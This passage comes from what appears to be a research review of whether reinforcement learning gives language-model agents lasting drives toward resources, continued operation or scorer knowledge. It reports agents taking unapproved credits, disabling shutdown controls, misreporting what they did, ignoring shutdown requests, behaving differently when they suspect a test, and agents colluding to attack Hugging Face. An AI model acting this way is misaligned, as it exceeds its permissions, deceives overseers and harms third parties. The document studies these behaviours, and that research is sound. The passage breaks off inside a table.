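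A small reward for a means can dominate an agent's behaviour, as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, so developers can't make a bonus for useful intermediate behaviour safe just by keeping it small.

### Discounting and the price of a detour

Researchers who train agents in small environments usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, of its full value, so it can hardly reinforce anything the agent did at the start. The keys-and-chests experiments used a factor of 0.999, at which the same reward would still count for about 0.37 of its value.

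According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models use no discounting (a discount factor of 1). A quota request on the third turn then gets full credit whether success comes ten turns later or a thousand. Long tasks can therefore reinforce early acquisitions, which heavy discounting would prevent.

Without discounting, delay also no longer reduces an agent's return. The keys agent lost a little return with each detour, but a language-model agent loses none unless it runs out of turns or its reward includes a penalty for length. In the earlier model, c falls to nearly zero. In this respect, language-model agents are more likely than maze agents to keep a useless habit.

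An experiment in *GEM* (2025) shows how strongly discounting affects detours. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". With smaller discount factors, the model made fewer guesses, down to the optimum of about 5.6, which requires halving the remaining range each time.

Ma and colleagues found that discounting hurts performance on harder tasks. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications where automatic tests check the final result. Changing the discount factor from 0.95 to 1 raised the success rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the lower factor, the two smaller models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than with ordinary GRPO. Their performance suffered most on medium and hard tasks, apparently because they skipped steps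 those tasks needed.

So developers have a good reason not to discount rewards, even though an agent then loses nothing by taking useless detours. There are exceptions, such as the turn-by-turn discounting in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes length penalties that vary with the model's level of reasoning effort. A length penalty discourages wordiness and long searches, but it would do little to discourage an agent from renting a server, which takes only a few dozen tokens.

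### Credit for individual turns

Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 for dividing credit more finely among a language model's actions. Ma and colleagues' method reruns a task's tests after every turn and rewards the turn with half the change in the share of tests passed. If the task is to move one alarm and disable two others, each correct change earns 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17. The model also receives the usual reward for completing the task.

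Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a critic instead, as PPO does. In one search agent's training, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates within an attempt. They therefore calculate credit mainly by turn and then adjust it for individual tokens. Both methods beat GRPO:

| Method | Model size | Test | GRPO | Credit by turn |
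|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 4 billion | AppWorld, familiar apps | 66.3% | 71.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | 4 billion | AppWorld, some unfamiliar apps | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | 35 billion | AppWorld, familiar apps | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues | 4 billion | BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 39.3% | 48.1% |
| Ren and colleagues | 30 billion | BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 41.8% | 50.3% |

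Ma and colleagues averaged three training runs. Their improvement came from crediting progress to the turn that made it. They also tried adding the final share of passed tests to the score of the whole attempt, which didn't consistently help. Ren and colleagues made one run for each method and model size, so part of their gain could be luck. Their method also differs from GRPO in more than how it divides credit.

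Neither method of assigning credit by turn clearly stops useless acquisitions from being reinforced. Ma and colleagues give each turn credit for everything the agent earns from then on. A quota request that changes no test result therefore gets the same credit as the turn after it, even when that next turn begins a productive stretch. Only comparison with attempts that skipped the request can distinguish the two.

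With a critic, the danger is greater. Ren and colleagues calculate the credit for turn t, before they divide it among tokens, as

A_t = δ_t + 0.8 × A_(t+1)

Here δ_t is the change in the critic's estimate over turn t, and on the last turn the actual reward replaces the next estimate. The final change has a weight of only 0.8^20, about 0.01, in the credit for a turn 20 turns earlier. Credit for an early acquisition therefore depends almost entirely on the critic. If spare quota has usually accompanied success, the critic's estimate may jump when the agent obtains some, and training then reinforces the request even if the agent never uses the quota.

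An accurate critic would raise its estimate only when the quota improves the agent's chances. The CoinRun agent's critic was inaccurate in that it associated reward with the end wall. A means could plausibly acquire value this way during training, independently of the current goal, but neither team tested for it.

*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead matches situations that recur across attempts. An action gets credit according to how much better the next situation usually turns out, so trivial actions in successful attempts get less credit. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *TSR*, do not change the credit rule. They have the agent search among several actions at each turn during training, which raised success rates by up to 15 percentage points.

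The most reliable way to find out whether a request helped is to restore the environment to the moment before it, then continue both with and without the request. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the request's effect, provided the continuations are otherwise the same. Without this method or further assumptions, the record of an attempt may not be enough to tell even whether the request helped or did harm. Assigning credit more accurately also can't make up for a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao tried a finer method of assigning credit in two safety gridworlds, and it changed nothing in either.

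### How much training there is to shape a drive

Language-model agents go through far fewer episodes than agents in small environments. One round of training in *Knowledge in the Harness* has 24 updates with about 50 tasks each and 5 to 16 attempts per task. That makes 6,000 to 19,200 attempts, with about 15 calls to the model in each. Ren and colleagues trained their search agents for 300 updates. A sample of eight batches from one run contained 2,048 attempts and 16,323 turns, which suggests the following totals if those batches were typical:

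| Training | Episodes or attempts | Steps or turns |
|---|---|---|
| Shields and monsters, 25-step agent | at least 120 million | at least 3 billion |
| Search agent, Ren and colleagues | about 77,000 | about 600,000 |
| One round, *Knowledge in the Harness* | 6,000 to 19,200 | 90,000 to 290,000 |

Totals for frontier models are harder to find, but the number of tasks gives a rough idea. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 85,267 agent tasks. Assuming eight attempts per task and 64 turns per attempt, the total would be about 680,000 attempts and 44 million turns. A single shield-collecting agent took nearly 70 times as many steps.

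A turn isn't the same as a step in a gridworld, since a model may write thousands of tokens in one turn, and a pretrained model doesn't need millions of episodes to learn how to move. A drive depends on how many chances training has to reward or penalize the acquisition. By the earlier estimate, the smallest detectable effect on the success rate is about 2 percentage points with the 1,200 groups in one round of *Knowledge in the Harness*, and about 0.3 points with 85,267 groups. Both figures assume groups of eight and a request in half of all attempts. If requests were rarer, detecting the same effect would take more groups.

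These amounts of training are enough to strengthen a means that clearly helps, but may well be too small to remove a habit of using it where it does slight harm, unless the reward penalizes the waste. In the shield experiment, the same number of steps had opposite results depending on whether the agent ever saw a world without monsters, so what the episodes contain probably matters more than the amount of training. DeepSeek's experience fits this, at least for ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model's training used no new algorithms, and attributes essentially all of its gains to larger and more varied sets of tasks and environments.

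Like Xiaomi's model, DeepSeek-V4 went through a stage in which a single student learned to match specialist models, in this case more than ten. That stage doesn't use reward, so the student will tend to copy a specialist's habit of requesting quota even in attempts where the quota doesn't help.

### Means that outlast an episode

In the cases so far, each episode starts afresh and the agent loses whatever it acquired in the last one. An agent with lasting memory, saved files or its own account could carry what it acquires from one job to the next. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches agents to keep notes in files, but each episode gets a private workspace. The agent can therefore learn to save things for later in the same job, but rewards from the next job can't reinforce what it saved in this one.

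If the same agent then works for a customer who lets files and servers persist, it faces a situation that was absent from its training, as the 25-step agents did. It might ignore what an earlier job left behind, or keep acquiring things it already has.

Developers could instead reward an agent for a whole series of jobs. Suppose, as an invented example, that each job has a 20% chance of needing a second server. The chance that at least one of ten jobs needs it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The gain from checking drops from 0.80c for a single job to 0.11c for the series, so a means that is useless for most jobs can become convergent because it lasts from one job to the next. Keeping the server between jobs would then be a reasonable precaution rather than a residual drive.

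When an environment never resets, wasting resources can also lower an agent's later reward enough for it to learn to conserve them. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in another gridworld that never reset, where each tree it chopped earned a point and trees grew back faster when more were standing. As the agent became competent, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave most of them standing. In runs where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree and could no longer learn to conserve them.

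## Resource-seeking and self-preservation in realistic tasks

If reinforcement learning teaches language-model agents to value money, computing power or continued operation for their own sake, they should pursue these things even when a task doesn't require them. But the explanation that best fits the maze results predicts drives only toward means that were useful in nearly every training task and easy to obtain. Coding and search agents would therefore be more likely to develop drives to gather information and finish the task than to acquire money or servers.

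A low rate of resource-seeking is therefore hard to interpret. It would count against the idea that reinforcement learning makes agents hoard in general, but the narrower explanation also predicts a low rate. Checking whether an agent keeps pursuing a means that is no longer useful is more informative.

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran this check in seven simulated office jobs. The agent works at a command line in a workspace that contains policies, logs and tools. Each job has an official procedure and a shortcut that, in most conditions, helps complete the job but breaks a rule. The prompt gives the objective but not the shortcut, which the agent has to find in the workspace.

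Ten models did each job three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. A program scored each run by checking the state of the workspace, so the scores didn't depend on how an agent explained itself. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The online explainer for *Instrumental Choices* breaks these down by job, with 240 runs of each:

| Job | Shortcut | Runs with the shortcut |
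|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud services going on a tight budget | Take credits from another team without approval | 37 |
| Roll out software during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls | 19 |
| Finish an analysis before a machine is retired | Interfere with the controls that retire it | 17 |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Disable the cost or shutdown controls | 6 |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use an unassigned account with higher limits | 4 |
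| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions | 2 |
| Get an audit report to pass | Move funds into a restricted reserve | 1 |

Credits, computing quota and a running machine are all convergent means, useful for many different goals. The tasks are weaker tests of self-preservation because they threaten a machine or a training run, which is not clearly the agent itself.

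The conditions change one feature of the job at a time. The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked route. The other counts can be calculated from the differences it reports between conditions, and all eight add up to 86.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
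| Baseline with a vague policy | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes, and nothing carries over afterwards | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Baseline with the official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

### When the official route fails

These agents responded mainly to what would complete the job. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, far more than any other change, while telling the agent that success was critical had no effect.

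In one pair of blocked runs, a team was about to run out of cloud credits. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both scaled down services and requested an extension, but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 then took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Across all jobs, agents did not take the shortcut in 82% of blocked runs.

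GLM-5.1 took exactly as many credits as it needed, whereas an agent that valued credits for their own sake would have had a reason to take more. In a different run, under the vague policy, Gemini 3 Flash reported that the team had 580 credits against a projected shortfall of 80. Part of that surplus may have come from the extension it had also requested. The scoring program recorded only that an unauthorised transfer had happened, not the number of surplus credits, which would have been the closest equivalent to the surplus keys in the mazes.

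### When the shortcut is useless

Two of the conditions come close to a test for a residual drive. The rules permitted the shortcut in both, but it helped with the job in only one. Agents took the useful shortcut in 17 of 210 runs and the useless one in 1 of 210, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. If usefulness made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of a difference at least this large in favour of the useful shortcut would be less than 1 in 10,000.

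The keys-and-chests agent did the opposite. If an indiscriminate drive had caused the 17 cases, about as many should have remained when the shortcut became useless. The agents were also permitted to use the shortcut, so a rule against it can't explain why they left it alone.

One case in 210 is a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 2.6%. A residual drive that appears in one run in ten across these models and jobs is therefore very unlikely, but one that appears in one run in a hundred would fit the data well. The interval also assumes that the runs are independent draws from one population, but they come from ten models with 21 runs each. A model that never took the useless shortcut in its 21 runs could still have a true rate as high as 13%.

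The test could also have missed a weak drive because agents left the shortcut alone in 92% of runs even when it was both permitted and useful. The official route worked, and models may have a strong habit of following documented procedures. In the task of saving a training run, the workspace for one supposedly permitted run still contained a colleague's note that put the shutdown controls off limits. A drive too weak to overcome this sort of restraint would not have shown up in either condition.

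As far as anyone has reported, the models had not trained on these jobs either. An equivalent of the keys-and-chests experiment would first train a language-model agent on jobs where extra credits nearly always helped. *Instrumental Choices* tests whether ordinary training has left a general drive toward credits or quota, not whether training could create one.

### Two models with most of the cases

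Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 29 of its 168 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 28, together accounting for 66.3% of the cases. Kimi K2.6 took it in 11 runs, no other model did so in more than 7, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate the gap between the Gemini models and the rest at 14.8 percentage points, with an interval from 3.4 to 28.4 when they account for the small selection of jobs and models.

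Gemini Flash had 17 of its 29 cases in the cloud-credit job, whereas Gemini Pro had between four and seven cases in each of five jobs. Pro's record looks more like a general readiness to take shortcuts. It needn't reflect a drive toward any particular means, because credits, maintenance overrides and borrowed accounts have little in common except that they help get the job done.

In a follow-up with three of the jobs, the two models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. The researchers tested three remedies separately: a reminder to report obstacles, a clearer statement of the rule in the prompt, and an approved way to close the job by recording what had blocked it. Each remedy reduced the shortcuts to 4 of 18 runs. The drop was larger for Pro, from 7 of 9 runs to none or one, than for Flash, from 6 of 9 to three or four.

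The third remedy worked, which fits a drive to finish, since most agents accepted a legitimate way to end the task when they had one. But a plain reminder worked just as well, so the agents may have been unsure how much the rule mattered.

The researchers also had three AI models review the record of every case, then ran a further AI-assisted check. They judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real attempts to complete the task by a shortcut. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it wrote something linking the shortcut to its objective. No human has validated the classifications, and the reason an agent gives may not be what caused its action. Two of the three doubtful cases were the only ones attributed to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appears to have followed the official procedure and set off a faulty detector.

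Agents' own reports were less reliable. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled the cost controls, restored them, and then claimed to have left them alone. The researchers don't treat these mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, but a measure of resource-seeking based on final reports would have missed these runs.

### Tests that look like tests

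A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the agents' responses and readable reasoning summaries and found 11 clear cases of such awareness in 1,680 runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." The agent avoided the shortcut in ten of the 11 cases.

Most of the 11 cases came from Gemini 3.1 Pro when the official route was blocked, a condition in which it often took the shortcut in the follow-up. Awareness may therefore have restrained it, but there are too few cases to tell. The 0.65% figure is a minimum because the search couldn't cover encrypted reasoning or awareness that a model never put into words.

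If awareness suppressed shortcuts, the overall rate of 5.1% is an underestimate. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is less affected, because the rules permitted both, so a model trying to look well behaved had about the same reason to avoid either kind.

Role-play can push the result the other way. Many earlier tests told a model a dramatic story about its imminent replacement, and a model that resists may be playing the part the story seems to call for. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept such threats out of their baseline conditions but acknowledge that they can't rule out role-play that is a deep feature of the models. On the persona account, all of an assistant's behaviour would be role-play in some sense, so no choice of prompt could remove it.

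According to a summary by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, March 2026) tested self-preservation, resource acquisition and goal-guarding in realistic scenarios. They report that base rates were low but highly sensitive to prompt snippets that promoted agency. A model told to act with great independence may draw on a drive it already had, or it may just behave as the prompt describes. High rates under such prompts don't distinguish between these explanations, but the low rates without them suggest that no strong drive operates by default.

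The two studies' rates aren't comparable because they measure different behavior. Hopman and colleagues searched transcripts for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal that the agent wasn't given in its task. An agent that openly transfers credits to finish its assigned job counts toward the 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices*, but it isn't scheming. An agent could also scheme without using any of the seven shortcuts.

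### Shutdown requests in recorded work

One way to make tests more realistic is to start from people's actual work with agents, as Biyani and colleagues did in October 2026 with recorded developer conversations. The overall rates in their shutdown tests hide large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Developer conversations | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check |
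|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models most prone to shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, yet it rarely resisted shutdown here. If its training had produced a single drive toward convergent means, we would expect high rates of both behaviors. The results are consistent with separate drives toward resources and continued operation, but also with a readiness to do whatever the latest message or obstacle seems to require.

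Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 13 times its rate on SWE-bench Verified. That is a large difference for a fixed drive to produce, but the two benchmarks also delivered the request differently. The request replaced the latest output from the agent's tools on SWE-bench and came after that output on Terminal-Bench.

If models resist the request because of a drive to finish the task, they should resist more when it comes near the end. There is no obvious reason for a drive to keep running to have this effect. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for the earliest requests to 1.2% for the latest, and from 1.6% to 6.1% for DeepSeek. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end, mainly because Qwen showed less suspicion of the request. In the developer conversations, it hardly changed. A drive to finish therefore probably explains some of the resistance,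 but not all of it.

The wording of the request mattered more. In the runs without signatures, a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop produced 20.6% non-compliance on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. When a human overseer ordered the halt, the rates were 0.9% and 3.1%. Kimi treated one budget warning as a deadline rather than an order to stop, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In 77% of the non-compliant cases in these runs, the agent carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay.

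To see how recognisable the tests were, the team asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored 0.95 or higher on average after the shutdown request. The developer conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to real deployment transcripts. The rate of resistance in the developer conversations fell between the rates on the two benchmarks, so the results don't clearly show that models comply only in obvious tests. However, the judges' estimates may differ from what the tested models recognised.

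These results provide little evidence about whether continued operation has become an end in itself. The agent still had work to do except when the team cancelled the task, so staying on was useful. Biyani and colleagues note that their tests cover goals given in the prompt and don't show how an agent would behave if it pursued goals acquired in training. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent a shutdown request from being sent.

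### Before and after reinforcement learning

None of these measurements can show that reinforcement learning caused a behaviour, because nobody ran the same tasks on earlier versions of the models. A better comparison would use *checkpoints*, copies of one model that its developers saved at different points in training.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) takes this approach with OLMo-3, an openly released language model, and looks at reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It measures the checkpoints with *InstrumentalEval*, a set of 76 prompts in six categories that includes self-preservation and resource acquisition. He, Li and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025 to ask whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such goals. A second model reads each answer and gives it a score z between 0 and 1. The *instrumental rate*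 is the share of answers whose score reaches a threshold of 0.5:

IR = (number of prompts with z at or above 0.5) / 76

Only a fairly large change would stand out with so few prompts. For example, if two checkpoints both had a true rate of 30% and answered each prompt once, their measured rates could easily differ by up to 15 points by chance, though comparing the answers prompt by prompt would reduce this noise. A difference of 7.6 points, the size of the effect of usefulness in *Instrumental Choices*, could go unnoticed.

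A further problem is that reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes, which can change the judge's error rate. For example, 20% of answers might be truly instrumental at both checkpoints, and the judge might catch all of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other answers before training and 15% afterwards, perhaps because they have become longer and more explicit about plans, the measured rate rises from 24% to 32% with no change in the behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* therefore also reports how often two judge models agree. Agreement shows that the labels are stable, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

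InstrumentalEval also scores a model's answers rather than its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to described scenarios are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model would do. They say the two settings differ in the inputs the model receives, the actions it can take, how its environment responds, and how it processes information internally.

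In their main example, a model is told that its weights will be retired tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An actual agent in that position might see lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, and an email about an upgrade that never mentions the agent. It would have to notice the threat, work out that it could copy itself, and take a series of steps that nobody had suggested. In the example, the prompt already includes the threat and the idea of copying, so the model only has to answer yes or no.

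Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is still empirically open. A clear change between checkpoints would at least show that reinforcement learning had altered something. But the objection is especially serious for residual drives, because an agent wastes effort on a useless means while working on something else, and a questionnaire that asks the model to judge that means is unlikely to reveal this.

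### Interest in how the work is scored

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found an unsanctioned way to communicate and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

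Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the benchmark, so their situation resembles the blocked condition in *Instrumental Choices*. They expected the scorer to reject any success reached in an unintended way, so learning about the scorer looked like the only way to pass. Their interest in the scorer was therefore a means to a current goal, based partly on a mistake, because OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check.

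Some of what the agents did looks less like an ordinary means to their assigned goal. They gathered information for the group by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. That fits the behavioural definition of a residual drive, because they pursued knowledge of the scorer even though this endangered the goal they had been given. But many of the agents that took these risks were short of budget or believed they could no longer pass, so they may have had little to lose. Other agents also pressured them. METR attributes participation in the attack to a belief that the research would be widely useful and to a general inclination to help peers.

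This account of motive relies on what the agents wrote. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they had other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, do much of the reading. They examined only agents that had joined the communication, so the transcripts are useful for understanding those agents but not for estimating how common the tendency is.

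Maze experiments could not have revealed an interest in the scorer, because the rule that computes the reward runs outside the simulated world, where the agent can neither see nor affect it. A language-model agent, however, may be able to read about its benchmark, guess how a grader works, or find the tests used to grade its code.

By the earlier reasoning about p and c, though, investigating the scorer can raise average reward even if it rarely helps, as long as each investigation subtracts little reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigating turns a failure (reward 0) into a success (reward 1) in 5% of training tasks and subtracts 0.01 every time. An agent that always investigates gains an average of 0.04 per task. Learning to investigate only where it helps would add just 0.0095 to that. Training would therefore favour investigating over ignoring the scorer, and put little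 pressure on the agent to be selective.

This depends on what the training tasks are like. If passing a test always required doing the task properly, studying the test would only help an agent understand the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, proposes that training on exploitable scorers teaches a model a transferable strategy of treating the evaluator as an object separate from the task, and that small exploits in one setting can then grow into manipulation in another. On this hypothesis, the interest in scorers comes from flaws in the reward, whereas the maze agents acquired their interest in keys from a correct reward.

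METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One hint that training shaped the agents' expectations of the scorer is that they worried it would examine their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this during reinforcement learning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning, but it also considers other sources, such as the paper that describes the benchmark.

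So the small experiments suggest conditions under which an interest in scorers might become a drive, and frontier training may well meet them. But nobody appears to have predicted this from the mazes before the incident, and the same reasoning would fit almost any low-effort behaviour that sometimes helps an agent pass. If agents kept studying a scorer when no score depended on it, that would be evidence of a residual drive. The incident includes no such case, because every agent was working on a scored task.

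## Which experiments would be most informative now

Four explanations of a residual drive remain open. The agent may come to value a means for its own sake because reward has often followed it. Training may fail to remove a useless habit because the habit rarely lowers the reward. The model may have learned the habit in pretraining. Or the agent may wrongly expect the means to help. More tests of released models would measure the rates of hoarding or shutdown resistance more precisely, but several of these explanations could account for almost any rate.

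The most informative experiments available now aren't very realistic, because telling the explanations apart requires control over the training, which is easiest to get in a toy world.

### A shared world and a shared measure

Most of these experiments could share a single text world. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trains language models in two text worlds that researchers could adapt: BabyAI, a gridworld simulator, and TextCraft, a game about crafting Minecraft items.

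Suppose the agent receives a goal such as taking a lamp to the cellar. For some goals, a locked gate blocks the way, and the agent needs a pass from a side room. The pass itself never earns reward, and fetching it lowers the reward by a small amount, c.

After training, the agent gets new goals in worlds where the gate is open, and is asked to use as few turns as possible. The measure of residual drive is the share of episodes in which it fetches the pass anyway, minus the share in which it makes the same detour to an object that has never been useful. The subtraction corrects for aimless wandering and any preference for one side of the map, which could partly explain GPT-OSS-20B's detours for a useless key.

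In half of the tests, the prompt also says that the pass opens nothing in this episode, and the agent has to confirm this before it moves. Detours made because the agent mistakenly thought the pass would open something should then stop.

### How many runs it takes

For a question about one finished model, the sample size is the number of test episodes. If the model never fetches the useless pass in n independent episodes, the true rate at which it does so is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, or roughly 3/n. So if there are no cases in 3,000 episodes, the rate is below about 0.1% with that confidence. If there is one case, establishing the same bound requires about 4,740 episodes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had a total of 210 runs with a permitted but useless shortcut, across ten models.

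Telling two finished models apart depends on how different they are. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates r₁ and r₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

episodes. For rates of 1% and 3%, that is 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765. For 10% and 20%, it is about 200.

To show that a difference in training changed how agents behave, researchers have to repeat the training, so these numbers don't apply to claims about training. Suppose one agent trained with a pass that was nearly always useful and another with a pass that was often useless. In 3,000 test episodes each, the first fetches a useless pass 12% of the time and the second 8%. The gap is more than five standard errors, so the two agents almost certainly behave differently. But two agents trained identically from different random starts might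 differ by as much.

If the true rates of identically trained agents have a standard deviation of s, detecting a difference of d between two kinds of training takes about 15.7 × (s/d)² training runs of each kind. With a hypothetical s of 15 percentage points and a d of 20, that is 9 runs of each kind, or 10 after a correction for small samples. Running more test episodes per agent hardly helps. In this example, if the average rate is 30%, going from 200 episodes per agent to 2,000 lowers the observed standard deviation only from 15.3 points to 15.0.

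Nobody knows how much a drive like this varies between runs, so a pilot should estimate that first. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 22 points in normalized reward across three runs of small networks trained on one of its control puzzles. With that much variation, the same comparison would take about 20 runs of each kind.

The table ranks six designs by how clearly they distinguish between the explanations. The costs are guesses and exclude staff time. They assume that training a 3-billion-parameter model once costs about $150 (one GPU for two days at $3 an hour) and that training a much smaller network costs $30.

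| Design | Mainly separates | Training runs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary how often the means is useless | Repeated reward from lack of a penalty | 40 | $6,000 |
| Start from random or pretrained weights | Pretrained knowledge and habits from effects of training | 80, small networks | $2,400 |
| Give goals as words, codes or reward only | Confusion about the goal from lack of a penalty | 30 | $4,500 |
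| Vary episode length and exposure separately | Slow credit assignment from missing experience | 60 | $21,000 |
| Test successive checkpoints of an open model | Inherited habits from later ones | 10, larger model | $11,000 |
| Register predictions from small environments | Useful small-environment findings from useless ones | 36 | $5,400 |

### Varying how often the means is useless

The simplest version would train agents on sets of goals with different values of p, the fraction of goals that the pass helps with. But raising p both weakens the pressure to check, (1 − p)c, and increases the number of times reward follows the pass, so either effect could explain a stronger drive at high p.

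Researchers can separate them by keeping the number of useful passes fixed. Take a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters and train every copy on 18,000 episodes. In 9,000 of these, the agent needs the pass. A varying number offer a useless pass, and the rest contain no pass at all. Here p counts only episodes with a pass:

| Episodes with a useless pass | p | c | Gain from checking, per episode with a pass | Drive if repeated reward creates an end | Drive if only a penalty removes it |
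|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Strong | Weak |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Strong | Moderate |
| 91 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Strong | Strong |
| 9,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Strong | Strong |

The last row tests whether seeing that the pass is useless is enough to correct a mistake, or whether an agent has to lose reward before it changes. These agents see a useless pass as often as the agents in the first row, but they lose no reward by fetching it. They should not fetch it in the tests if seeing is enough, and should keep fetching it if they have to lose reward first. Researchers should test the starting model before any of this, because a habit from pretraining would already show up there.

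Ten runs for each of the four rows makes 40 runs. The training algorithm needs some care, because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small penalties and would shrink the differences between the rows. The result would also bear directly on transfer, since the second row corresponds to the 10% threshold in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

### Random weights and pretrained weights

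The transport formula is missing a measure of how agents with prior knowledge respond to the training that produces drives in agents without it. To measure this, researchers can train the same network twice in the pass world, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists suitable public checkpoints of GPT-2 small, Pythia and OLMo 3, beginning at step 0, before the network has learned anything. Repeating the experiment from later checkpoints would show how much pretraining it takes to change the result.

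A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so it almost never reaches a goal and reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by first training networks of 5 to 50 million parameters to imitate a large language model's successful episodes. In a text world of household chores, a 10-million-parameter network trained only by imitation completed 67.2% of test tasks. Smaller networks then trained with PPO averaged 74.4%, compared with 67.9% for the model they had imitated.

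Both networks should learn from the same demonstrations, which a short program can provide. Demonstrations from a large model would spoil this comparison, because the blank network would copy that model's habits as well. The demonstrations should include only episodes in which the agent needs the pass or no pass exists, so that neither network sees an example of what to do with a useless pass.

Half of the agents would know the object as a "key" and half by a made-up word such as "dax". With p high in every case, the explanations lead to different patterns:

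| Explanation | Random weights, either word | Pretrained, "key" | Pretrained, "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
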